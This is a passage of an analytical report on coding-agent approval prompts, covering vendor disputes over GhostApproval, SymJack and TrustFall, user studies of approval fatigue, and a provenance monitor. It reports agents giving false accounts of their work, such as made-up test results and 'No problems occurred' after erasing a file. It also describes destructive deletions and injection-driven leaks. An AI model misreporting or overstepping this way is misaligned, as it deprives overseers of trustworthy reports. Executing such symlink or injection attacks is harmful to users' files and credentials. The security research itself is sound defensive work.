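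Even if a thorough search found no cases of harm, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred. Users notice a deleted database as soon as their website stops working, but they may not notice a stolen password because it still works for them. The thief may use it months later, when nobody remembers what an agent ran. In 8% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell what the user knew, the affected user never learned of the harm. Security researchers reported those cases, which typically involved silent theft of login details.

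The records may not reveal an attack either, since a log can leave out the same information as the approval prompt, as OpenClaw's did on Windows. A company that worked out what happened might still keep it private.

### Why the reports cannot give a rate

Suppose that people approve $N$ actions in a year and that $H$ of those approvals lead to harm. If a fraction $r$ of the harmful cases become public, the number of public reports is $R=rH$, and the rate of harm per approval is

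$$\frac{H}{N}=\frac{R}{rN}$$

The study gives no value for $R$, because it doesn't count reports in which someone approved the harmful action. Nobody has published $N$ or $r$ either. With the same number of reports and approvals, the estimated rate would be a thousand times higher if one harmful case in 10,000 became public than if one in ten did.

The fraction of cases that people report surely also differs between kinds of harm. People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a damaged file they restored in a minute, and they can't report a theft they haven't noticed. Among reports that made clear whether the user noticed the harm immediately, Zhong and colleagues found that 83% of users did. That figure covers only cases that became public, so the share among all harmed users could be much lower. For the same reason, leaks of secrets may be more common than their 17% share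 suggests.

Cases where an approval prompt worked are even harder to find. In one of the 290 reports, Copilot proposed deleting a whole folder when the user had asked it to move a file, and the approval prompt gave the user a chance to stop it. Most people who refuse a bad command presumably never report it, so public reports can't show how much harm approvals prevent.

Users and investigators usually have to work out the cause afterwards, often from incomplete records. In one report, the logs didn't contain the exact command that had deleted a user's files. In another, five agents were running and the user couldn't tell which one was responsible. The agent's own explanation may be unreliable. Of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 11% describe false claims about what had happened, such as made-up test results or recovery steps. This is a reason to be cautious about the explanation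 in Davidov's screenshot, although the missing photos support its main point.

Official explanations can change too. Nolan describes internal Amazon documents that originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of outages in early 2026. According to CNBC, someone removed that reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Researchers could classify the outages differently depending on which version of the documents they saw.

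Vendors could produce better numbers than outside researchers. Anthropic has published how many Claude Code users write broad allow rules and how many sessions start without prompts, so it can measure at least some of what happens around approvals. To calculate a useful rate, vendors would also have to connect each approval with its later effects, including those the user never reported.

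## Are these vulnerabilities or the user's responsibility?

After Claude Code deleted his live database, Alexey Grigorev said he had over-relied on it, and Amazon attributed its outage to user error. But security researchers usually report a product flaw when they find that an approval can lead to something the user never saw. The vendor often replies that the user agreed to it.

### How vendors classified the same reports

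Researchers reported each of three findings to several vendors, so the replies are easy to compare. Wiz reported GhostApproval, in which an approved edit follows a symbolic link to a sensitive file. Mindgard reported that agents load changed project configuration without asking the user again. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) describes another symbolic link attack.

In SymJack, the user opens a hostile project and sees a request to copy a video file into a documentation folder. The file contains settings, not video, and the destination is a link to the agent's configuration. If the user approves the copy, the next time the agent launches it starts an MCP server chosen by the attacker, which runs with the user's access rights. Adversa AI demonstrated this on products from six companies.

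| Vendor | GhostApproval | SymJack | Changed project configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside the threat model; closed as "Informative" | Out of scope | "Informative" |
| Google | Fixed | Declined as intended behaviour | "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior" |
| OpenAI | – | Declined as a false positive | "Informational / P5" |
| Cursor | Fixed, with a CVE | Duplicate of an earlier report | – |
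| AWS | Fixed, with a CVE | – | – |
| Augment | Acknowledged, no fix announced | – | – |
| Cognition (Windsurf) | Acknowledged, no fix announced | – | – |
| GitHub | – | No reply by 27 May 2026 | – |
| xAI | – | No reply by 27 May 2026 | – |

A dash means that the researchers don't mention a report to that vendor. The GhostApproval column shows the position on 8 July 2026.

By Wiz's own count, three of the six vendors (AWS, Cursor and Google) had treated GhostApproval as a vulnerability and fixed it, though Wiz calls this a majority. AWS's case also has little bearing on consent, because Amazon Q changed the file before the user could respond, which is a fault on almost any view. Only Cursor and Google fixed products in which the user had approved the edit first, as in Claude Code.

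Google deployed its fix for GhostApproval on 22 May 2026. Four days later, Adversa AI reported that Google had declined the SymJack report, reasoning that a victim who downloads a hostile project and approves a command is attacking themselves. Google may have treated the two differently because the harness's own prompt named the wrong file in GhostApproval, whereas in SymJack the prompt showed the exact text of the command and the deception came from the project. Neither report says that Google relied on this distinction.

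### What the labels mean

Many companies take these reports through bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's programme runs on a platform called HackerOne, and OpenAI's on one called Bugcrowd. The labels in the table have fairly specific meanings:

- **Informative** is HackerOne's label for a report that contains useful information but doesn't call for a fix.
- **P5** is the lowest of Bugcrowd's five priority levels, which it also calls "informational". Companies rarely pay for such a report.
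- **Won't Fix – Intended Behavior** means that Google accepts the description of what the product does and wants the product to do it.
- **Out of scope** means that the programme's rules exclude reports of this kind, however serious the effect.
- **Duplicate** means that someone else reported the same underlying flaw first. Cursor told Adversa AI that SymJack was a new way to exploit a flaw it already knew about, so its answer is closer to agreement than to refusal.

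None of these labels means the researcher got the facts wrong. OpenAI came closest to saying so when it called the SymJack attack theoretical, although Adversa AI had a working demonstration.

The classification of a report can also change. Tenable reported on 12 February 2026 that hostile configuration could start an MCP server without approval in Anthropic's add-on for automated builds. The next day, a HackerOne bot labelled the report "informative" and called the problem a configuration issue. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report the same day and later fixed the flaw.

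A flaw can have a CVE number and still be disputed as a vulnerability. According to Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability*, Anthropic closed two reports as informative even though both have CVEs. Anthropic compared the behaviour to git's credential helper, a program that git starts to look up a password. Phoenix Security considers the comparison accurate but draws the opposite conclusion, because git's helper has had seven CVEs of this type since 2020 and git added protections after each one.

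Anthropic's bug-bounty policy of 7 May 2026 also allows an outcome between fixing a reported problem and rejecting the report. A report that leads the company to describe a risk in its documentation can earn $100.

### The vendors' case

Anthropic has explained its position in the most detail. It told Wiz that the attack was outside Claude Code's threat model because the user had confirmed that they trusted the directory and then explicitly confirmed the edit.

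Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes a fuller reply from Anthropic. The report concerned hostile configuration that ran after the user switched to another branch, which is a parallel version of the same project. Anthropic answered that this was "working as designed". In its view, trusting a folder covers the project's configuration and anything the user later downloads into the folder, including other branches. It does not intend the trust prompt to protect the user from malicious changes to a trusted project.

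This position makes practical sense. Programmers who download a colleague's changes usually run them soon, by testing or building the project. An attacker who can change the project could therefore hide harmful code in a test, and it would run whether or not anyone used an agent. A new warning about MCP servers would not prevent this attack.

The vendors also argue that other people check later changes. Mindgard reports that Anthropic expects users to rely on normal development practices, such as code review and pull requests, which let others inspect a proposed change before it becomes part of the project.

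Another argument is that a tool has to act on the authority its user gives it. In a section of its security documentation headed "User responsibility", Anthropic has told users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." In its bug-bounty policy, Anthropic applies the same reasoning to accept-edits mode, which lets Claude Code change any file in the working folder. If other software then runs one of those files, Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible. OpenAI argued similarly that SymJack crosses no security boundary, because the user approves the copy.

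Finally, more prompts can make people less careful. OpenAI told Mindgard that asking again after every configuration change could cause approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. It added that if several programming tools each introduced such a prompt, users might have to approve the same change several times. Mindgard accepts that this second problem is real but doesn't think it justifies having no check.

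### What does a trust decision cover?

Mindgard mainly objects that users can't tell from the trust dialog how much they are agreeing to. A user sees only the files as they are that day. If approval also covers every future change by any contributor, Mindgard argues, the vendor should state that in the dialog. This is a modest demand, because a vendor could meet it by adding a sentence, without changing its threat model.

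Both sides cite VS Code as a precedent, but they point to different features. Anthropic compares Claude Code's folder trust with VS Code's Workspace Trust, which doesn't prompt the user again when they download new content. Mindgard cites VS Code's separate confirmation for MCP servers. Anthropic's comparison supports its view of folders in general, but the separate confirmation is the closer match for MCP servers, provided that it also covers changes made by a colleague.

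Under Claude Code's own design, too, trusting a folder does not approve everything in it. According to Anthropic's documentation, servers defined in a project have their own approval prompt. In March 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Anthropic fixed a bug that made the trust dialog silently enable all of a project's servers. Anthropic wrote in the release note that users would now see the separate dialog for each server "as expected". Yet when Adversa AI reported TrustFall, in which a project's settings skip that dialog, Anthropic replied that trusting the folder was consent to the whole configuration.

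Adversa AI found another inconsistency. Claude Code ignores some risky settings when they come from a project's files, including the one that turns on auto mode, but it accepts the settings that approve the project's own MCP servers. Anthropic answered that the settings affect different parts of the product, and that treating some more strictly is an extra layer of defence. That is coherent, since a company can protect users beyond what it promises, but users still have no simple way to tell which parts of a project's configuration they approved when they said yes.

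The flaws that Anthropic has accepted make its position clearer:

- A project could act before the user had trusted it. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe flaws that let a hostile project run commands and steal the keys that Claude Code uses to reach Anthropic's service. The researchers worked with Anthropic on the response.
- Claude Code broke a rule the user had set. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) records that a user could forbid access to a file, but Claude Code could still read it through a symbolic link.
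- A program got out of the sandbox. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes a sandboxed program that could create a link leading outside the project, which Claude Code itself then followed when writing a file.

CodeAnt AI found that, on macOS, a sandboxed command in one project could write a settings file into a neighbouring project. If the user already trusted the neighbouring project, Claude Code ran a command from the new file the next time the user opened that project. Anthropic confirmed the flaw, rated its severity 7.7 out of 10 and paid a reward.

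In both CodeAnt AI's attack and Mindgard's, new configuration in a folder the user trusted earlier runs without a prompt. The difference seems to be that CodeAnt AI's file came through a hole in the sandbox, while Mindgard's came with an ordinary download. Anthropic's threat model is consistent on this point, but it classifies attacks by their route, which is unlikely to matter to a user whose password has been stolen.

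Anthropic has applied this view of trust beyond folders. VentureBeat describes a similar pattern across four disclosures. One concerned how MCP starts local servers, which Anthropic called expected behaviour.

### Who can best detect the danger?

The argument from code review depends on somebody inspecting a change before it can do harm. Mindgard replies that reviewers easily miss a one-word edit to a configuration file. Immersive Labs' case suggests a more basic problem, that a change can do harm while it is being reviewed. Reviewers often switch to the proposed version of a project to examine it. If they then open Claude Code there, perhaps to help with the review, it can run the new configuration before they have read it, so the review doesn't protect them. In its reply, Anthropic explicitly places malicious pull requests outside the threat model.

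Mindgard compares the problem with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated builds. When an outside contributor's pull request would trigger a build, GitHub may hold the build until a project maintainer approves it. GitHub also advises maintainers to be especially alert to changes in the files that define these builds. The comparison partly supports the vendors' position, since GitHub still depends on a person reading the change. But GitHub asks for approval before the code runs and tells the person which files to look at.

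A harness can easily detect that a configuration file has changed or that a link leads outside the project. According to Mindgard, Codex already computes a fingerprint of each project's configuration, but it doesn't use the fingerprint to cancel an old trust decision. A harness can't easily determine whether a new MCP server is an attack or a colleague's sensible improvement. The user may know, or can ask the colleague, but only after learning about the change. It is therefore reasonable to hold users responsible for judging changes, but much less so for discovering them.

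Users can also protect themselves by changing their settings. Rony Utevsky, who led the TrustFall research, told Help Net Security that a company's administrators can switch off automatic approval of project MCP servers in a way that no project can override. His colleague Alex Polyakov said that Adversa AI had rarely seen companies do this, and that the details are hard to understand, particularly for "vibe coders", people who leave most of the programming to an AI.

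The fatigue argument applies to only some of these reports. It is irrelevant to GhostApproval and SymJack, because the user already sees a prompt, which would only need to show the real destination. Similarly, a vendor could list MCP servers in an existing trust dialog, as Google does in Gemini CLI. Protecting users from changed configuration, however, requires an additional prompt. If Mindgard is right that these configuration files rarely change, fatigue is a weak reason not to add one, though it would be a stronger reason for a team that edits its shared configuration every day.

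### Does a misleading prompt void consent?

Wiz argues that a user who approves an edit to a project's settings file has not agreed to change the file that controls who can log in. It calls such consent "formally present but substantively empty", though it says it has no definitive answer to the wider question of who should be responsible. Adversa AI says informed consent requires the prompt to describe the action accurately and give the user enough context to judge whether it is safe.

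Anthropic's answer depends heavily on the user's earlier decision to trust the folder, which already contained the link. But Claude Code normally asks about edits even in trusted folders, and those prompts would have little purpose if trusting the folder settled the matter. They are useful because people can trust a project in general and still want to refuse a particular change.

Anthropic's own advice also depends on accurate prompts. Its documentation tells users to review commands before approving them and to verify changes to critical files. In GhostApproval, the prompt shows a proposed change to an unimportant file, so users don't have the information they need to meet this responsibility.

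The user had some clues, but they don't make the prompt accurate. Cursor, for example, displayed the text the agent was going to add, and an experienced programmer might wonder why a project's settings file needed a login key. A very careful user could also have checked the folder for symbolic links before starting. These are reasons to be cautious with unfamiliar projects.

SymJack is a harder case because the prompt was accurate and the computer ran the exact command the user saw. No prompt can list everything a command might do, so almost no approval would be valid if every unmentioned effect invalidated it. A reasonable test is whether the harness could easily have found the missing fact and whether that fact would have changed a sensible user's answer. The destination of a symbolic link meets both conditions. The `git commit` hook meets neither as clearly, because a harness would have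 to work out what the hook does, and many developers would want it to run.

By this test, GhostApproval is a vulnerability in the products that showed an approval prompt before acting, and SymJack probably is too. TrustFall is also a fault in the dialog when the harness has the information that a server is about to start but the dialog doesn't show it. Changed configuration is a more open question, because the vendor's answer depends on a real choice about how long trust should last.

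Anthropic often acts as if it agrees that prompts should be accurate. According to its release notes, version 2.1.69 of Claude Code fixed a prompt that offered only to allow reading from a folder when a further command was attached to the request. The fix made the prompt show that command. Version 2.1.113 began showing certain multi-line commands in full in the session record, which the notes describe as "closing a UI-spoofing vector". In its bug-bounty policy, Anthropic also describes flaws that bypass the permission prompt as vulnerabilities and says it is working on a broad repair for them.

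The distinction may be between an attack that avoids the permission prompt and one that gets the user to approve it. When Anthropic rejected SymJack, it cited an exclusion for symbolic links and aliased commands used to get around permission prompts. Adversa AI thinks that rule was meant for shortcuts that developers create on their own computers, not for links planted by an attacker. The main text of the 7 May policy doesn't contain this exclusion, which may come from another version or from rules for individual products.

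### Anthropic's earlier warning and Wiz's test

Anthropic said Claude Code had included a symbolic-link warning since version 2.1.32 in February 2026, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz received this claim only the day before publication. Anthropic also said that it had added the warning after an internal review, and that an earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

That claim and Wiz's result on the later version 2.1.42 can both be true if the warning existed in that version but didn't appear in Wiz's test. They conflict if Anthropic means the warning covered the case Wiz reported.

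Incomplete coverage is the likelier explanation, because other gaps remained after February. Version 2.1.69, released on 5 March, fixed a fault in accept-edits mode that let Claude Code create files outside the working folder through a linked folder. Adversa AI's tests in May also found that the warnings varied from file to file:

| File behind the link | Version 2.1.128 | Version 2.1.129 |
|---|---|---|
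| The project's MCP configuration | No warning | Calls the file sensitive, but shows the link's path |
| The user's global Claude Code configuration | No warning | Names the real file and calls it sensitive |
| A private login key outside the project | Shows the link's folder, not the real file | Mentions the key's folder only in the "always allow" answer |

Adversa AI says in its summary that the newer version shows the real destination, but this comparison fully supports this only for the global configuration. The evidence is also indirect, because SymJack copies files through the command line, while Anthropic's statement was about the prompt for its editing tools. Adversa AI does say that the editing tools' warnings were based on the path as written, which would explain Wiz's result if it was also true in February.

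It is also possible that Wiz recorded the wrong version, or that a later release temporarily broke the warning. Anyone with the old releases could check by running Wiz's test on versions 2.1.32 and 2.1.42, but neither company reports having done so.

Anthropic's statement is good evidence that it was working on the problem before Wiz contacted it, but much weaker evidence that the warning protected users from this attack. In its first reply, on 15 February, the company did not mention a warning and relied entirely on the user's two approvals. In *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, clinesec considers that reply more revealing than the flaw, because Anthropic first assigned responsibility to the user even though it had already worked on the problem. A simpler explanation is that the person or system handling the report didn't know about the recent change.

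### How users classify these failures

There is little systematic evidence of how users classify these failures. Most of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected were bug reports, so their writers presumably thought something was wrong with the product. But people who blame themselves have less reason to file one, so these writers are a poor sample of users in general.

People disagree about how to classify prompts that show only part of a command. The user who complained about Codex's shortened prompt treated the omission as a fault in the product, while Zhong and colleagues counted such prompts under "user". OpenClaw's developers treated several similar omissions as security vulnerabilities and published fixes.

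Users don't always blame the product. Grigorev mostly criticised his own decisions, and Amazon, which both developed and used Kiro, accepted that its staff had made the error. But neither case involved an approval prompt that named the wrong file, so they are weak evidence of how a victim of GhostApproval would assign blame.

Vendors tend to judge an attack by whether it crossed a boundary they had promised to defend, while users are more likely to judge it by whether they agreed to what happened. A vendor can therefore classify a report as "informative" when the person who filed it sees a serious failure, even if both understand the facts.

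Much of the dispute depends on what people think they are agreeing to. Adversa AI says that a reasonable user takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it, and Mindgard says that users don't take it to cover all future changes. Under Anthropic's threat model, approval counts as consent to both. Neither Adversa AI nor Mindgard reports asking any users. A researcher could show people the dialog and ask whether "yes" would let Claude Code start a program that a new colleague adds next month. The answers would show whether the dialog explains the vendor's security boundary, though not where that boundary should be.

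## Why are these failures hard to foresee?

Vendors and researchers disagree about who should stop a harmful action, but often neither the user nor the harness can see the harm coming. The text of a command leaves out much of what the command does, and steps that are harmless individually can together produce a result the user has forbidden. People also stop reading approval prompts, and some faults appear only when separately built parts work together. These difficulties don't excuse every failure, because programmers have known about some of the underlying flaws for decades.

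### What a build command can do

Cargo is the standard build tool for the programming language Rust, and `cargo build` turns a project's source code into a program. Cargo also builds the packages that the project uses, and any of them can include a build script that Cargo runs on the programmer's computer, so the command's effects depend on the project. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a script hidden in a hostile package reads a private login key when `cargo build` runs. The approval prompt would look the same without that package.

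To predict what a command will do, a reviewer would need to know the project's settings, the contents of every package and build script, and which programs those scripts call. A different package version can change what the command does, and a person answering an approval prompt has only a few seconds to work this out.

Harnesses mostly check a command's wording rather than its effect. Zhong and colleagues counted 120 default rules for shell commands in Codex, written in about 4,700 lines of code, and 122 in Copilot for VS Code. In 52 of their 290 reports, a filter of this kind failed because it checked only the wording. Many different commands can delete a file, so a rule against the usual one misses the rest. Adding rules helps with this problem, but does little about permitted commands that can do very different things depending on their arguments and surroundings.

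Even a short command can mislead. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The command line treats an unquoted tilde as the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that folder instead. Even if an approval prompt had displayed the full command, only a user who knew this convention would have noticed the danger.

The model doesn't reliably recognize these failures either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists honest mistakes among the causes of dangerous actions, such as an agent treating a resource as test-only when other people depend on it. Agents also often don't notice the damage afterwards. Zhong and colleagues describe one that reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. In the reports of actual or demonstrated harm that recorded the agent's reaction, they found that 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

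An agent writes new commands for each task, and a session can run to hundreds of steps, so the vendor can't list in advance the commands its harness will have to check. Ordinary automation is easier to test because it runs commands that someone has already written. Many of a command's effects are easy to observe after it runs, since the operating system can record which files changed, but the user has to decide whether to approve it beforehand.

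### Harmless steps with a forbidden result

Predicting the effects of each action separately would still not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains a prompt injection, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It later asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name is ordinary. If the user agrees, the auditor receives the raw invoice rows that the user said not to send.

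Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. The approval prompt describes the action correctly but leaves out where the file's contents came from. Asking the user about the earlier steps might not help, because copying rows into a local file looks harmless before anyone proposes to send the file.

People tend to judge each step by its own risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. That preference is sensible for a single action, but once an agent has read something private, it can leak it in a later message.

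Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each of them one of four approval interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some had as many as 12 steps.

| What the volunteer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
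|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The action with its exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the result | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

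The last interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's restriction word for word and the combined effect in plain language. In the invoice example, it shows the reviewer that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still has to decide whether this breaks the instruction.

Most of the improvement came with the extra information, and the benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjustment, volunteers' rate of forbidden approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. The ledger should have helped most with violations that depended on a link across several steps, but volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these with each interface.

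Not all the forbidden requests were well disguised. Volunteers who saw only a short description still refused 45% of them, perhaps because some had a visible fault, such as a prohibited recipient. Half of the requests were forbidden, far more than a real user is likely to see, so the percentages would probably differ in daily work.

The researchers also tested the software that supplies the ledger's facts. This monitor keeps track of where each file's contents came from. If the agent writes a file $z'$ using the inputs $z_1,\ldots,z_k$, the monitor gives the new file the combined ancestry of all of them:

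$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1)\cup\cdots\cup L(z_k)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the set of sources behind $z$. The raw invoice rows stay among the sources of `report.csv` even if the agent copies or renames the file. A permitted file of totals would also have those rows among its sources, because the agent has to add them up. The monitor therefore has to consider how the agent made the file as well as what it started from.

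The monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations. Of the 80 that could be recognised only from earlier steps, it flagged 69, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of those steps. This is good evidence that the final request often doesn't contain the information a reviewer needs. When the monitor also blocked the actions it flagged or couldn't assess, the number of runs with forbidden effects fell from 52 of 120 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another, but each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks. The tests used two small models and scenarios written for them. The monitor can enforce only restrictions that someone has stated, and it missed more violations when it couldn't see every step.

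Refusing a single step has a similar limit, because the agent can't know from the refusal alone whether the user objects to the command or to its result. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that they had refused several requests from Codex during a debugging session. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. This is one person's recollection, and users often want the agent to find another way.

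### How carefully people read prompts

Asking the user is supposed to catch what the software misses, but it only works if the user reads the request. Research on browser warnings and consent dialogs raised doubts about whether users do so long before coding agents existed. According to Hossain and colleagues, this research found that people accept familiar-looking dialogs without much thought, although a warning's design makes a large difference. Researchers have now measured this for agents too.

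Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, then gave the figure as 97% in August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 3% of prompts deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. This comparison is weak, because people can reject a plan just because they want the work done differently.

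An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers know which request is dangerous. Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

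This is the most direct available measurement of whether people notice a danger in a coding agent's prompt. It may overstate how careless people are at work, since the testers used an environment built for the study and had none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to let auto mode replace most prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline during sessions, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, so testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early in other ways.

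The testers could see the dangerous command on the screen, but in GhostApproval the prompt showed a harmless-looking file name, so even a careful reader had much less to notice.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who don't work in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's requests. Each approval prompt described the action accurately in everyday language. Participants who had to answer a prompt for every action still approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions.

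Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. In this group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 35% let it read private messages. The study shows that people often approve things they didn't ask for, but it doesn't show how many would later regret it.

In Yan's study, a second group first wrote standing rules for what the agent could do, so they saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They still approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and argues that a system which refers 500 actions a day to a reviewer can be less safe than one which refers five. Yan's results don't fit a simple version of this argument, in which fewer prompts would be expected to make people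 more careful.

This group's prompts weren't a fair sample, because actions that a participant had banned never triggered a prompt. But when Yan counted those bans as refusals, 148 of 245 unrequested actions (60%) still went through. Yan also recruited extra people only for this group, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully random one. Still, reducing the number of prompts doesn't guarantee better answers.

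People give a more flattering account of their own behavior. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The survey and Anthropic's study involved different people, so their results can't be compared directly, but a gap this large suggests that people overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 31.8% said they check which file the request names, which is sensible but doesn't protect them against GhostApproval.

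The interviews help explain the numbers but add no new ones. One practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours. Expertise also matters, because technical users can judge the raw text of a command but other people usually can't, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for approval.

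Users who tire of approval prompts can also turn off later ones. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used bypass-permissions mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. So a vendor that relies on a prompt to catch a rare danger can't assume that the user will see it.

### Faults between components

A product can fail even when each of its parts does what its developers intended. In GhostApproval, the prompt named a symbolic link, but the edit changed the file the link pointed to. Testing the prompt and the editing tool separately with ordinary files won't reveal this fault, because the prompt will show the right name and the tool will change the right file. To find it, someone has to test an edit through a symbolic link and compare the file named in the prompt with the file changed on disk.

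Wiz doesn't report how the vendors tested their products, so it is only an inference that they tested these parts separately. But other failures have the same pattern. Zhong and colleagues found that in 77 of the 290 reports, a restriction on the agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to the command line. For example, if a user forbade the agent to read a file, the harness's own file reader would refuse to open it and so pass a test, but the agent could still display the file with a shell command.

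Sandboxes can create a similar gap. When a command fails inside the sandbox, some harnesses ask the user whether to run it again without one. The sandbox has worked correctly, but its protection now depends on how carefully the user reads that prompt. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests push users to turn the sandbox off altogether. Zhang and colleagues showed that in Codex, a saved approval could also let a later command run outside the sandbox, so a rule that seemed to be about prompts also affected the sandbox.

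The model may detect a danger that the approval prompt leaves out, as several of Wiz's tests showed. A call to edit a file contains a path and the new text but no field for warnings, so a harness that builds its prompt from the call has none to show. Claude Code's prompts for shell commands include a description line, but a manipulated model could use it to falsely reassure the user.

Vendors have a good reason to keep the model's words away from whoever approves its actions. In auto mode, Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. This hides honest warnings as well as false reassurances. A harness could instead display the model's warnings and ignore its reassurances. A false warning would only interrupt the user, although frequent ones would worsen approval fatigue. Anthropic already adds a warning when a web page or file seems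 to contain a prompt injection, but the warning goes to the agent rather than the user.

A better channel would not be enough on its own, because the model can already stop and raise a concern in the chat, or decide not to propose the edit. Augment's agent recognised the real file in the chat but did not treat that as a reason to stop.

### What developers could have checked

Symbolic links were a foreseeable danger. As SecurityWeek points out, programmers have known about this flaw since the early days of the Unix operating system. Researchers at Wiz started by asking what would happen if they gave a coding assistant a symbolic link. They made the discovery on 10 February 2026 and sent their first report to a vendor two days later.

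The problem had become easier to exploit, because a sentence in a project's instructions was enough to make the agent write through the link. But prompt injection was also a known problem by then, so developers had reason to test the two together. Anthropic says it added a warning after an internal review, which also suggests that a vendor looking for the problem could find it.

Wiz suggests that vendors missed the flaw because they were releasing products quickly in a competitive market. This is plausible, but Wiz offers no evidence from inside the companies. Some vendors may have considered such attacks and decided not to defend against them, in which case they foresaw the risk and knowingly left it to their users.

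Stale checks are almost as old a problem, and a simple test can find many of them. A developer can approve an MCP server, change the command behind its name, restart the agent, and see whether it asks for approval again. Mindgard found that Claude Code did not. For the shortened commands in OpenClaw, a test could compare the text in the approval prompt with the command that runs. Neither test requires guessing how an attacker would exploit the flaw.

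The right test looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, and any vendor has a long list of old weaknesses to test for. But these products edit files and store permissions, so file links and outdated approvals should be near the top of that list.

Other parts of the problem are unpredictable. A vendor can't know which package will turn malicious next month, what a build script will do in a project it has never seen, or which series of harmless steps an agent will choose, though it can know that all of these will happen to someone. A team can decide beforehand which files and passwords any build can reach, even though it can't test a build against a malicious package that doesn't exist yet.

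## What leads vendors to fix these failures or leave them?

Vendors don't always fix the faults they know about. Cursor changed how it approves MCP servers within two weeks of a report, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google declined to make a similar change to their own agents. Vendors explain these decisions by citing their threat models, but money, competition and the law may also influence them. Little evidence comes from inside the companies, so outsiders mostly infer these influences from published rules and dates.

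### Who pays when an approval fails

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist, applied similar reasoning to computer security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), using cash machine fraud as one example. In the United States, a bank that rejected a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. According to Anderson, the banks in those countries grew careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

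The same logic applies to a vendor deciding whether to repair an approval prompt. Suppose the repair costs $c$, including engineering time and any customers it annoys, and would prevent losses of $B$. If the vendor would bear a fraction $s$ of those losses, it gains from the repair only when

$$sB > c$$

The vendor and its users together gain from a repair whenever the losses it prevents, $B$, exceed its cost, $c$. In a hypothetical case, a repair costs €100,000 and prevents €1 million in losses. A vendor that bears 5% of those losses would save €50,000, so it would be better off leaving the flaw alone. The vendor's share of the losses, $s$, includes both compensation and the money it loses if customers leave after a well-publicised attack.

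Users bear some of these losses, as Alexey Grigorev did when he had to get his database restored. But in their published replies to researchers, no vendor compares the cost of a loss with the cost of a repair. The theory that vendors decide what to fix based on who bears the losses is therefore plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

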